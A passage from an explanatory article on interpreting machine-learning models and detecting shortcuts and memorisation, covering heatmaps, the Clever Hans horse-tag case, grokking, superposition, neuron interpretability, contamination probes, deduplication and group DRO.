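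Deleting the asthma column and retraining is a worse repair, because the model can still pick up the effect of asthma through related columns. The pneumonia data also include wheezing. Suppose asthma lowers the score by 0.5 and wheezing has no effect of its own, but 80 of 100 asthmatic patients wheeze, compared with 90 of 900 others. A linear model fitted to the score with wheezing as its only input will give wheezing a weight of about -0.22. Caruana therefore recommends keeping such variables during training, so that their effects are visible, and editing the fitted model afterwards.

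### When named coefficients mislead

This repair works only if the asthma term contains the whole asthma effect. When features are correlated, a model can divide an effect between them in odd ways. Suppose two blood tests measure nearly the same thing, and three patients have these results:

| Patient | Test A | Test B | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

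A linear model without a constant fits these data exactly with a weight of -4 on test A and 5 on test B. A reader might conclude from these weights that a high result on test A is protective. If the last patient's severity had been 2.5, the weights would have been 6 and -5, and the reader might have concluded the opposite. Yet both models make the same prediction for any new patient whose two results are equal, so it is safer to interpret the coefficients of correlated inputs as a group.

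Caruana and colleagues give a similar warning about their graphs, some of which would change if they added or removed a correlated feature and retrained the model. The graphs accurately describe how the model computes its predictions, but they don't show what causes patients to die.

Models also become harder to read as the number of features grows. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues used 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to go through, so they sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's score and examined the top six for three patients. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the four largest contributions came from counts of previous hospital stays. This method shows exactly how much each term contributed to a single prediction, but a fault in a term that nobody looks at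 would go unnoticed.

### How a heatmap assigns relevance

An image network's inputs are pixels rather than named columns such as "asthma". Explanation methods for such networks often score each pixel and display the scores as a heatmap over the image. The methods differ in what the score measures.

The simplest method is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. It can miss a cue that has already had its full effect. Suppose the output is min(1, 2t), where t is the strength of a cue and equals 1 in this image. A slight change in t doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, although removing the cue would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplying by the difference between the two images. Here the gradient is 2 over the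 first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1 and the whole output is attributed to the cue.

Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts with the output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of a unit, and zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to that unit, usually its activation times the connecting weight. Consider a tiny network that scores a photograph for "horse" from a caption tag t and the animal's shape s, both equal to 1:

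h₁ = max(0, 2t + s) = 3, h₂ = max(0, s) = 1, score = h₁ + h₂ = 4

The first unit receives 3 of the 4 points and the second receives 1. The first unit passes 2 of its points to the tag and 1 to the shape, and the second passes its point to the shape. The tag and the shape end up with 2 points each, which add up to the score of 4.

Real networks also have negative contributions. If a unit receives +10 and -9.9, dividing by their sum of 0.1 produces very large relevances of opposite sign. Researchers avoid this by adding a constant to the denominator or by treating positive and negative contributions separately, and the heatmap depends on which rule they choose. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, checked their heatmaps by replacing parts of an image with random content, starting with the most relevant. The classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced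 parts in random order. The rule that did best on this test loses some of the relevance, so the inputs' relevances no longer add up to the output.

### Horses and a caption tag

Hand-designed features can be as hard to interpret as those a network learns. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network. The other used Fisher vectors, a way of describing images designed before deep learning took over. To compute a Fisher vector, a program summarises the edges in many small patches of the photograph, compares each summary with 256 typical ones, and records the average differences. It does this for the whole image and for seven parts of it. By Bach and colleagues' formula, this produces about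 330,000 numbers, and a linear classifier assigns a weight to each.

The two classifiers were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which is 100% when a model ranks every horse photograph above all the others, was 80.45% for the Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the network. But the heatmaps showed the network's relevance on the horse and rider, and the Fisher vector classifier's concentrated on a small tag in the bottom left corner that named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

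Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, because only the tag changed.

The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them. It classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat". This reliance on water was hard to detect from its average precision on boats, which was 70.88% compared with the network's 77.20%. In an earlier study of the same two classifiers, Bach and colleagues concluded that test error was a poor guide to what the models had learned about horses and boats.

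Although people had defined all 330,000 features, nobody can say whether a particular difference between the patches in one part of an image and typical patch 117 should count as evidence of a horse. The pneumonia model was easy to interpret because it had few features and each meant something to a doctor. A linear classifier lacks both advantages when its hand-designed features are numerous and abstract. The design may also have encouraged the shortcut, since describing parts of the image separately makes it easy to use a tag that always appears in the same corner.

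The two classifiers had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show that learned features resist shortcuts better. The network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), and was then adapted to the benchmark, while the Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the benchmark. A network trained from scratch on the benchmark alone might have used the tag too.

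Heatmaps can also correct a misleading comparison of scores. According to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier used show-jumping hurdles as a cue for horses, even though both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles. The network used the horse and rider, who were often jumping towards the camera in those pictures. Erasing the hurdles would test this more directly.

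### The padding fault

The network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded oblong ones by repeating their border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this padding added smooth strips of sky, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

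They found the fault by clustering the heatmaps. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks each heatmap to 20 by 20 values, links it to the most similar heatmaps, and looks for groups with few links to the rest. In one small group of aeroplane photographs, the relevance was along the top and bottom borders. Clustering the photographs wouldn't have isolated this behaviour, because it also groups pictures that merely look alike.

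To test this suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the borders in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of aeroplane photographs, with random noise lowering it most and plain sky blue least. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue borders raised the score. The network did not depend mainly on the borders to recognise aeroplanes, but the researchers warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false alarms.

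Someone looking through heatmaps is more likely to find a fault if the cue appears often. The chance that 20 randomly chosen heatmaps include none from images with the cue is about 1% if a fifth of the images contain it, but 82% if one in a hundred does. Clustering examines every heatmap, so it can pick out a group too small to show up reliably in such a sample. A person still has to recognise that a group is suspicious, and a cue that leaves no distinctive pattern in the heatmaps will not form a group.

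### A test with planted cues

Explanation methods found the horse tag and the padding, but these successes don't show how often the methods fail. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting faults themselves. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the images in one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

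A network may not use a planted cue, as the experiments with audio classifiers showed. The researchers therefore added the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the cue. They kept networks for which more than 85% of the images switched, and compared them with normal networks for which fewer than 10% switched with any of the three cues.

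The tests covered three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps from four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). The second was a concept method called TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the investigator defines with example images. The third used influence functions to list the training images that most affected a prediction.

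The table gives visual similarity scores for the hand X-ray heatmaps. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. An ideal heatmap here puts all the relevance on the planted cue.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, against the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
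| Network that uses the blur, against the ideal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Normal network shown a tag, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag-using and normal networks, on images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but barely highlighted the blur. More seriously, the third row shows that heatmaps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, although those networks ignored it. A bright spot on a tag therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this mistake by cutting the tag out.

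TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results looked the same for faulty and normal networks. When a network relied on one of these cues, influence functions ranked more training images containing it near the top, but an investigator would have to start from a test image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

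Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the people had trained a machine-learning model before. The table shows the median ratings of classifiers that relied on a planted cue.

| What people saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
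| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people a little more cautious, but people clearly rejected the faulty classifiers only when they had both a warning and the concept scores. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since people who saw influential training images gave the normal classifiers a median rating of 3 as well.

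People struggle with simpler models too. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study in which participants found it hard to spot the mistakes of a linear model of house prices, even though they had its coefficients. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted something they already knew, but few people have such firm expectations about a coefficient for floor area.

For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues recommend using explanations to check an existing suspicion. The investigator should choose an image that contains the suspected cue and explain the score of the class linked to that cue. Searching explanations of ordinary images for anything unusual is much less reliable.

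### Information that people cannot see

The similarity of 0.37 in the last row of the heatmap table counts as weak, so the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks did differ on images without the tag. But this kind of score cannot show whether the difference was related to the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this problem with artificial heatmaps. Those designed to reveal a cue scored 0.991 on this measure, and those of pure noise scored 0.996.

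They replaced the similarity score with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from, then measured its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks. If the explanations contain no information about the fault, the accuracy should be 50%. The table shows the range over three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise) on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes.

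| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (solid shapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72-83% | 99-100% |
| Influential training examples | 80-89% | 68-87% |
| Concepts | 71-74% | 57-72% |

Heatmaps therefore contained a lot of information about the fault, even when a person could see nothing unusual in them. On 3dshapes, the classifier was right for at least 98% of images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unconnected with it. On dSprites, accuracy on such images was only 59% to 69%.

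This answers part of Adebayo and colleagues' objection, but it doesn't help an investigator find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, half of which relied on the same cue it was later tested on. Anyone who could build that training set would already suspect a particular cue, and could test it with less work by adding it to some images or removing it. Cardozo and colleagues also used toy images, and a classifier trained on one planted cue might not recognise the effects of another.

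The result for images without the cue is still informative about the networks themselves. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut for one class can change the features a network extracts from images of unrelated classes.

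## Examining the representation inside the network

Fine-tuning has made commercial models reproduce novels they had not reproduced before, so the text must already have been in their weights. An investigator with access to a model's weights and activations can look for such text directly, without getting the model to output it. Researchers have come close to fully explaining what a network learned in training only for very small networks. In large networks, they have found several signs that tend to accompany memorisation, but none yet that reliably separates a stored answer from a computed one.

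### A network that adds by rotation

In *Grokking*, Power and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime number, in which results wrap around like the hours on a clock. One network learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. It answered nearly all the training pairs correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. For most of that time, anyone comparing training error with test error would have concluded that the network had only memorised the training pairs. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

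Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then designed an even simpler network to examine its parameters closely as it learned (Quanta Magazine, 2024). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. Storing those answers takes only about 26,000 bits, so the network, with more than 200,000 parameters, had plenty of room to memorise them.

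The finished network instead used trigonometry. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.

1. The network turns a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same with b.
2. It multiplies these values to get the point for the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) - sin(wa)·sin(wb), and similarly for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b-c)), which it computes as cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc).

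For the right answer, a+b-c is either 0 or 113. Both correspond to a whole number of turns, so the score is 1. With k = 1, the neighbouring wrong answers score 0.998, so a small error in the calculation could change the result. The network avoided this problem by adding the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

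Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies by looking for waves in the weights and activations. They then tested the explanation by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five made the network much worse, while deleting the others did no harm.

### Internal measures that changed before the test error

The researchers used their knowledge of the algorithm to define two new measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss after they delete everything except the five key frequencies from its output. If it is low, the trigonometric algorithm is enough to produce the right answers. The excluded loss is the training loss after they delete only the key frequencies. If it is low, the network can get the training pairs right without the algorithm, which here means it has memorised them.

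| Phase | Steps (approximate) | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0-1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400-9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400-14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the ordinary error curves barely changed for 8,000 steps while the network was replacing its stored answers with the algorithm. The test loss stayed high because the stored answers still interfered on unseen pairs. For example, if the algorithm adds 3 to the score of the right answer but the stored answers add 8 to the score of a wrong one, the network still gets that pair wrong. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the algorithm can fit all the training pairs with smaller weights than the stored answers need. Weight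 decay therefore gradually removed the stored answers, and the test loss dropped once they were too weak to interfere.

These measures would not have helped anyone decide at step 5,000 whether to continue training, because computing them required the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues had identified from the finished network. The sum of the squared weights can be computed without the frequencies, and it also fell before the test loss did. But weights can shrink for many reasons, so a fall in this sum is a much less specific sign.

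### Why this network could be explained

Modular addition is an unusually easy case. The researchers knew the intended function exactly, could run the network on every possible input, and had a branch of mathematics that describes repeating patterns. The network had one layer and used five frequencies, so they could check each step of the explanation. None of this is true of a network that recognises pneumonia. For example, nobody can write down the intended function from pixels to diagnosis.

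Even for modular addition, a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues describe networks that learned the same task with a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies on a line that identifies the answer, but when the two points are nearly opposite, the average is close to the centre of the circle and the scores become less decisive. Both kinds of network can answer every pair correctly, so accuracy does not reveal which algorithm a network uses. The investigator has to look at the activations, or check whether the scores depend on the difference between a and b.

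### More features than neurons

In larger networks, it is hard even to tell what each neuron (a single unit in a hidden layer) represents, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations.

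Two neurons are enough to represent five features this way. The activations of the two neurons define a point in a plane, and the five features are assigned directions 72 degrees apart. To read out a feature, the next layer measures how far the point lies in that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative results with 0. If only the first feature is present, it measures 1, its neighbours measure 0.309 and the other two measure -0.809, so only the first feature remains after the subtraction. But if the first and third features are both present, each measures only 0.19, while the second, which is absent, measures 0.62. The next layer then detects the second feature and misses the two that are present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network might mistake "dog" and "heart" for "apple". Superposition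 therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons could represent only two features, along the diagonals of the plane of their activations. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

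*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a 2023 study from Anthropic, connects this geometry with overfitting. Henighan and colleagues trained toy models to compress thousands of features, most of them absent in any one example, into a hidden layer with as few as two units, and then to reconstruct them. When the training set was small, the activations for the individual training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, and the directions of the features looked disorganised. When the training set was large, the directions of a few features formed the polygon instead. The models had stored examples in the first case and features in the second, and the test error peaked at training set sizes in between (a form of double descent). With two hidden units, the difference is visible in a plot, but a real network has thousands of units in each layer and no known list of features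 to plot.

### The dispute over single neurons

Superposition led many researchers to stop studying neurons directly and train a second model to untangle the features. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata had helped to popularise the older view with the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which appear in both kinds of picture.

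In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. On this account, a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings mostly develop from one another during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

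A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 interpreted only about 1.7% of neurons. *I Can See Everything* objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 of its neurons, sampled at random. That is still a very large increase, although the tools and the standard for "one meaning" have also changed. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata also says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single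 thing.

Later work relies less on such judgements. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and gave them to a second model. Using only a neuron's description, the second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

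Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that someone examining a prediction can ignore most neurons, but many remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply by a pseudonymous group, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. By comparison, doctors could look through all 56 graphs in the additive pneumonia model.

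### Readable neurons and stored facts

If these results hold up, deep networks regain part of the advantage of hand-designed features. An auditor could search the descriptions of neurons for cues that don't belong to the intended function, much as an analyst looks for a column called "hospital". This would help more with shortcuts than with memorisation. A neuron that responds to the Titanic would presumably be active whether the model is reciting a paragraph about the ship from its training data or writing a new one. Memorisation depends on whether the model would have produced the same words without that paragraph in its training set, which can't be determined from a description of what activates a neuron.

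Stored facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. In one model, the same neuron helps produce the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. When this neuron is active, it is helping to produce "John", but its activity doesn't show which fact the model is recalling or whether the model learned that fact from one page or many.

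Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, approached the problem from the other end. They wrote facts into a layer of a transformer with a formula, without any training, so they know exactly how the layer stores them. The simplest memory of this kind is a matrix that pairs each key k (such as a country) with a value v (such as its capital), where both are lists of numbers:

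W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by one of the keys returns its value, plus some interference from keys that point in similar directions. Someone who has only the matrix can't always recover the list of facts stored in it, because different lists can add up to the same matrix. For example, any two perpendicular keys of length 1 in a plane produce the identity matrix if each key has itself as its value. An investigator may therefore still have to guess a key and see what comes out, which is also how extraction from a prompt works.

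Examining a model's internal representation can still help when its answers are misleading. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Examining the neurons helped to show how, although the investigators knew which knowledge to look for.

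### Spiky activations in image generators

Diffusion models can show overfitting more directly, by storing copies of training images in their weights. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this for a denoising network with one hidden layer. If the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are different enough from one another, training can settle into a solution where each image has a unit whose weights are a scaled copy of it.

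Suppose a training image, written as a list of pixel values, has length 1, and the noise level is 0.2. By the paper's formula, with negligible weight decay, the unit that stores the image has an activation of 0.98 when the network receives that image, and every other unit stays at 0. The activations therefore have a single spike, such as (0.98, 0, 0, 0), and the network outputs 0.96 times the stored image. If the network trains on many similar images, its units store common patterns of variation instead, and a new image might produce activations such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

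Experiments with small networks agreed with the theory. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on five photographs of faces, the five faces were visible in its weights, whereas a network trained on 10,000 faces learned general patterns. They report the same contrast in large generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they used the spikes to detect memorised images accurately without knowing the prompt. Real training sets are uneven, so one model can memorise where it has few examples and generalise where it has many.

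The theory shows that such a solution exists, not that every memorising network reaches it, so the evidence for large models comes from the experiments. The sign may not carry over to language models. Tigges and colleagues found that a few strong activations dominate in these models for text in general, so a spike alone would be weak evidence that a language model is reproducing memorised text.

### Curvature of the loss

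Another sign comes from the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian in influence functions contains the same information. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo et al., 2025) builds on earlier evidence that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights.

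A direction in the weights that only one memorised example uses can have higher curvature than a shared direction for that example, but lower curvature when averaged over many examples. Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples. All of them use one direction, which has a curvature of 1 for each example and so an average of 1. Only one memorised example uses a second direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts those that many examples share at the top and those that only a few use at the bottom, without anyone having to identify the memorised examples first.

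Merullo and colleagues tested this by removing the low-curvature parts of the weights in language models and image classifiers. The language models recited much less of their training text, including passages that the researchers had not singled out. They also became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text suffered little. Average curvature indicates how widely a model uses some part of its weights, so a low-curvature part may hold either a memorized paragraph or a useful skill that is rarely needed.

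### Why a contamination probe can mislead

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To look for contamination, an investigator runs the model on benchmark questions it may have trained on and on others it has not seen, records the activations h from one layer, and fits a linear rule:

score = w·h + b

If the rule can distinguish the two groups on questions that were not used to fit it, the model may contain some trace of having seen the first group. Testing on held-out questions is essential because the rule can overfit too. With 2,048 activations per question, a linear rule can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 questions, including a random one.

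A more serious problem is that a probe will use any difference between the two groups of text. *Excess Separability*, a study by Florian Braun from August 2026, measured this on WikiMIA, a popular test set whose "seen" texts are older than its "unseen" ones, a flaw it shares with many early studies of membership inference. A classifier that never used the language model under test could tell the two groups apart with about 86% accuracy. An earlier activation probe had reached an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. On models contaminated on purpose, with seen and unseen questions from the same benchmarks, its AUC was only 0.540 for questions that occurred once in the training data and 0.519 for questions that occurred twice, both close to chance.

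Braun reads the activations before the answer appears. A probe that reads them after the model has processed the answer may only detect that the answer is easy for the model, which the benchmark score already shows.

### A corrected probe that found nothing

Braun's method tries to subtract the effect of differences in the text. It needs twice as many unseen questions as suspect ones. Half of them serve as the comparison group. The other half go into a placebo test, in which Braun splits unseen questions into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the suspect and comparison groups do. The model saw neither placebo group in training, so any success in telling them apart must come from the text. The statistic compares the two results across the layers:

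T = Σ w_ℓ · (A_ℓ - P_ℓ)

A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ on the real groups, and P_ℓ is its accuracy on the placebo groups. The weights w_ℓ add up to zero, so T depends only on differences between layers. Suppose that between an early layer and a later one, accuracy rises from 55% to 62% on the real groups and from 55% to 61% on the placebo groups. With weights of -1 and +1, T is (62 - 61) - (55 - 55) = 1 percentage point, although accuracy on the real groups rose by seven. Braun then shuffles the labels many times, refitting the probe each time, to see how often chance alone produces a value that large.

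In simulations, this procedure kept the false alarm rate close to the intended level, while simpler versions sometimes gave false alarms in most cases. On real models, placebo accuracy on WikiMIA varied by up to 29 points from layer to layer, so a method that assumed it was constant would have been badly wrong.

The hardest test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had put a random part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into its training data and kept the rest out, so the seen and unseen questions differed only by chance. The table gives the p-values, first treating the placebo result as exact and then including its uncertainty.

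| Copies in training | Text the probe read | p, placebo treated as exact | p, uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Whole record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Whole record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One result initially looked like a detection, but it came from the questions with 7 copies, and those with 50 copies should have left a stronger trace. It also disappeared once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the placebo result, which varies with how the unseen questions are split. In all four tests, that uncertainty was larger than the chance variation the method had originally allowed for, so the correction that removes the bias also adds a lot of noise.

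The model may still contain some trace of the questions. A linear probe can miss a more complicated trace, and in simulations the method could reliably detect only differences of about one to two accuracy points or more. Braun also tested only one deliberately contaminated benchmark. But Oren and colleagues had detected leaked test sets in a model of this size by comparing published and shuffled orders. An auditor who suspects that a benchmark file leaked should therefore try that comparison before training a probe.

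## Repairing the model and testing the repair

In a small traditional model, a repair takes minutes and its effect is immediately visible. Deleting the squared term from the quadratic in the three-point example and refitting moves the prediction at x = 4 from -0.2 to 3.55, close to the true value of 4. An analyst can also penalise large weights and watch the coefficients shrink, or change one by hand, as Caruana and colleagues could redraw the asthma term. In a deep network, a fault may involve millions of weights rather than a single term that can be deleted. Several cues may also carry the same information, as when each of about 36 regions of a chest X-ray was enough to identify the hospital.

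The choice of repair depends on the fault and on how much the investigator already knows about it.

| Fault | Repair | What the investigator must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Stored passages, leaked test items | Remove duplicates and train again | What counts as a duplicate |
| Shortcut | Give more weight to the worst-served group | The cue, and whether each training example contains it |
| Shortcut | Retrain the last layer on balanced data | The cue, and whether each example in a smaller set contains it |
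| Shortcut | Remove internal features | The intended function, well enough to recognise what is irrelevant to it |
| Stored text or answers | Unlearning | Which texts or questions the model may have stored |

### Removing duplicates

An analyst who finds a duplicate row in a table of patients can delete it and refit the model. Removing duplicates from web text requires more elaborate methods. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a collection of web pages, even though its creators had already tried to remove duplicates.

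They tried two methods. One looks for runs of 50 tokens that occur more than once and deletes the repeats. The other compares whole documents, so it also catches pages that differ only in a date or a place name. It measures the overlap s between two documents as the number of five-token runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. C4 has 360 million documents, too many to compare every pair, so the method uses random signatures that select a pair for closer inspection with probability

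P(selected) = 1 - (1 - s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

A pair with an overlap of 0.8 has a 99.5% chance of selection, and a pair with an overlap of 0.5 has a 0.04% chance. At 0.7 the chance is only 30%, so the method misses many reworded copies.

Lee and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and cleaned collections, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.926% of the generated tokens were in sequences of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. Removing similar documents reduced this to 0.189%, and removing repeated sequences reduced it to 0.138%. The models trained on cleaned data did about as well as the original model on most held-out text, and sometimes better. They did worse on held-out pages with near-copies in the original training set. A successful repair should have this effect, because the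 original model's performance on those pages came partly from memorization.

This repair works without anyone knowing which passages a model has stored, but the model has to be trained again. It also doesn't remove passwords or medical records that occur only once. Carlini and colleagues confirmed that models trained on the cleaned data memorised less, and suspect that some repeated text remained because no method finds every near-copy in hundreds of gigabytes. Lee and colleagues add that some repeated text is worth keeping, such as the line that credits a quotation to its author.

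### Weighting the worst-served group

Removing duplicates doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on, because many distinct images can share the same kind of background. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) addresses shortcuts by changing what training minimises. Its Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and about 95% of the birds have the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

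Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over the model: max over groups g of L_g

L_g is the average training loss in group g, and the four groups are the combinations of bird and background. The program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight.

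| Training method on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| The same, with an allowance for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

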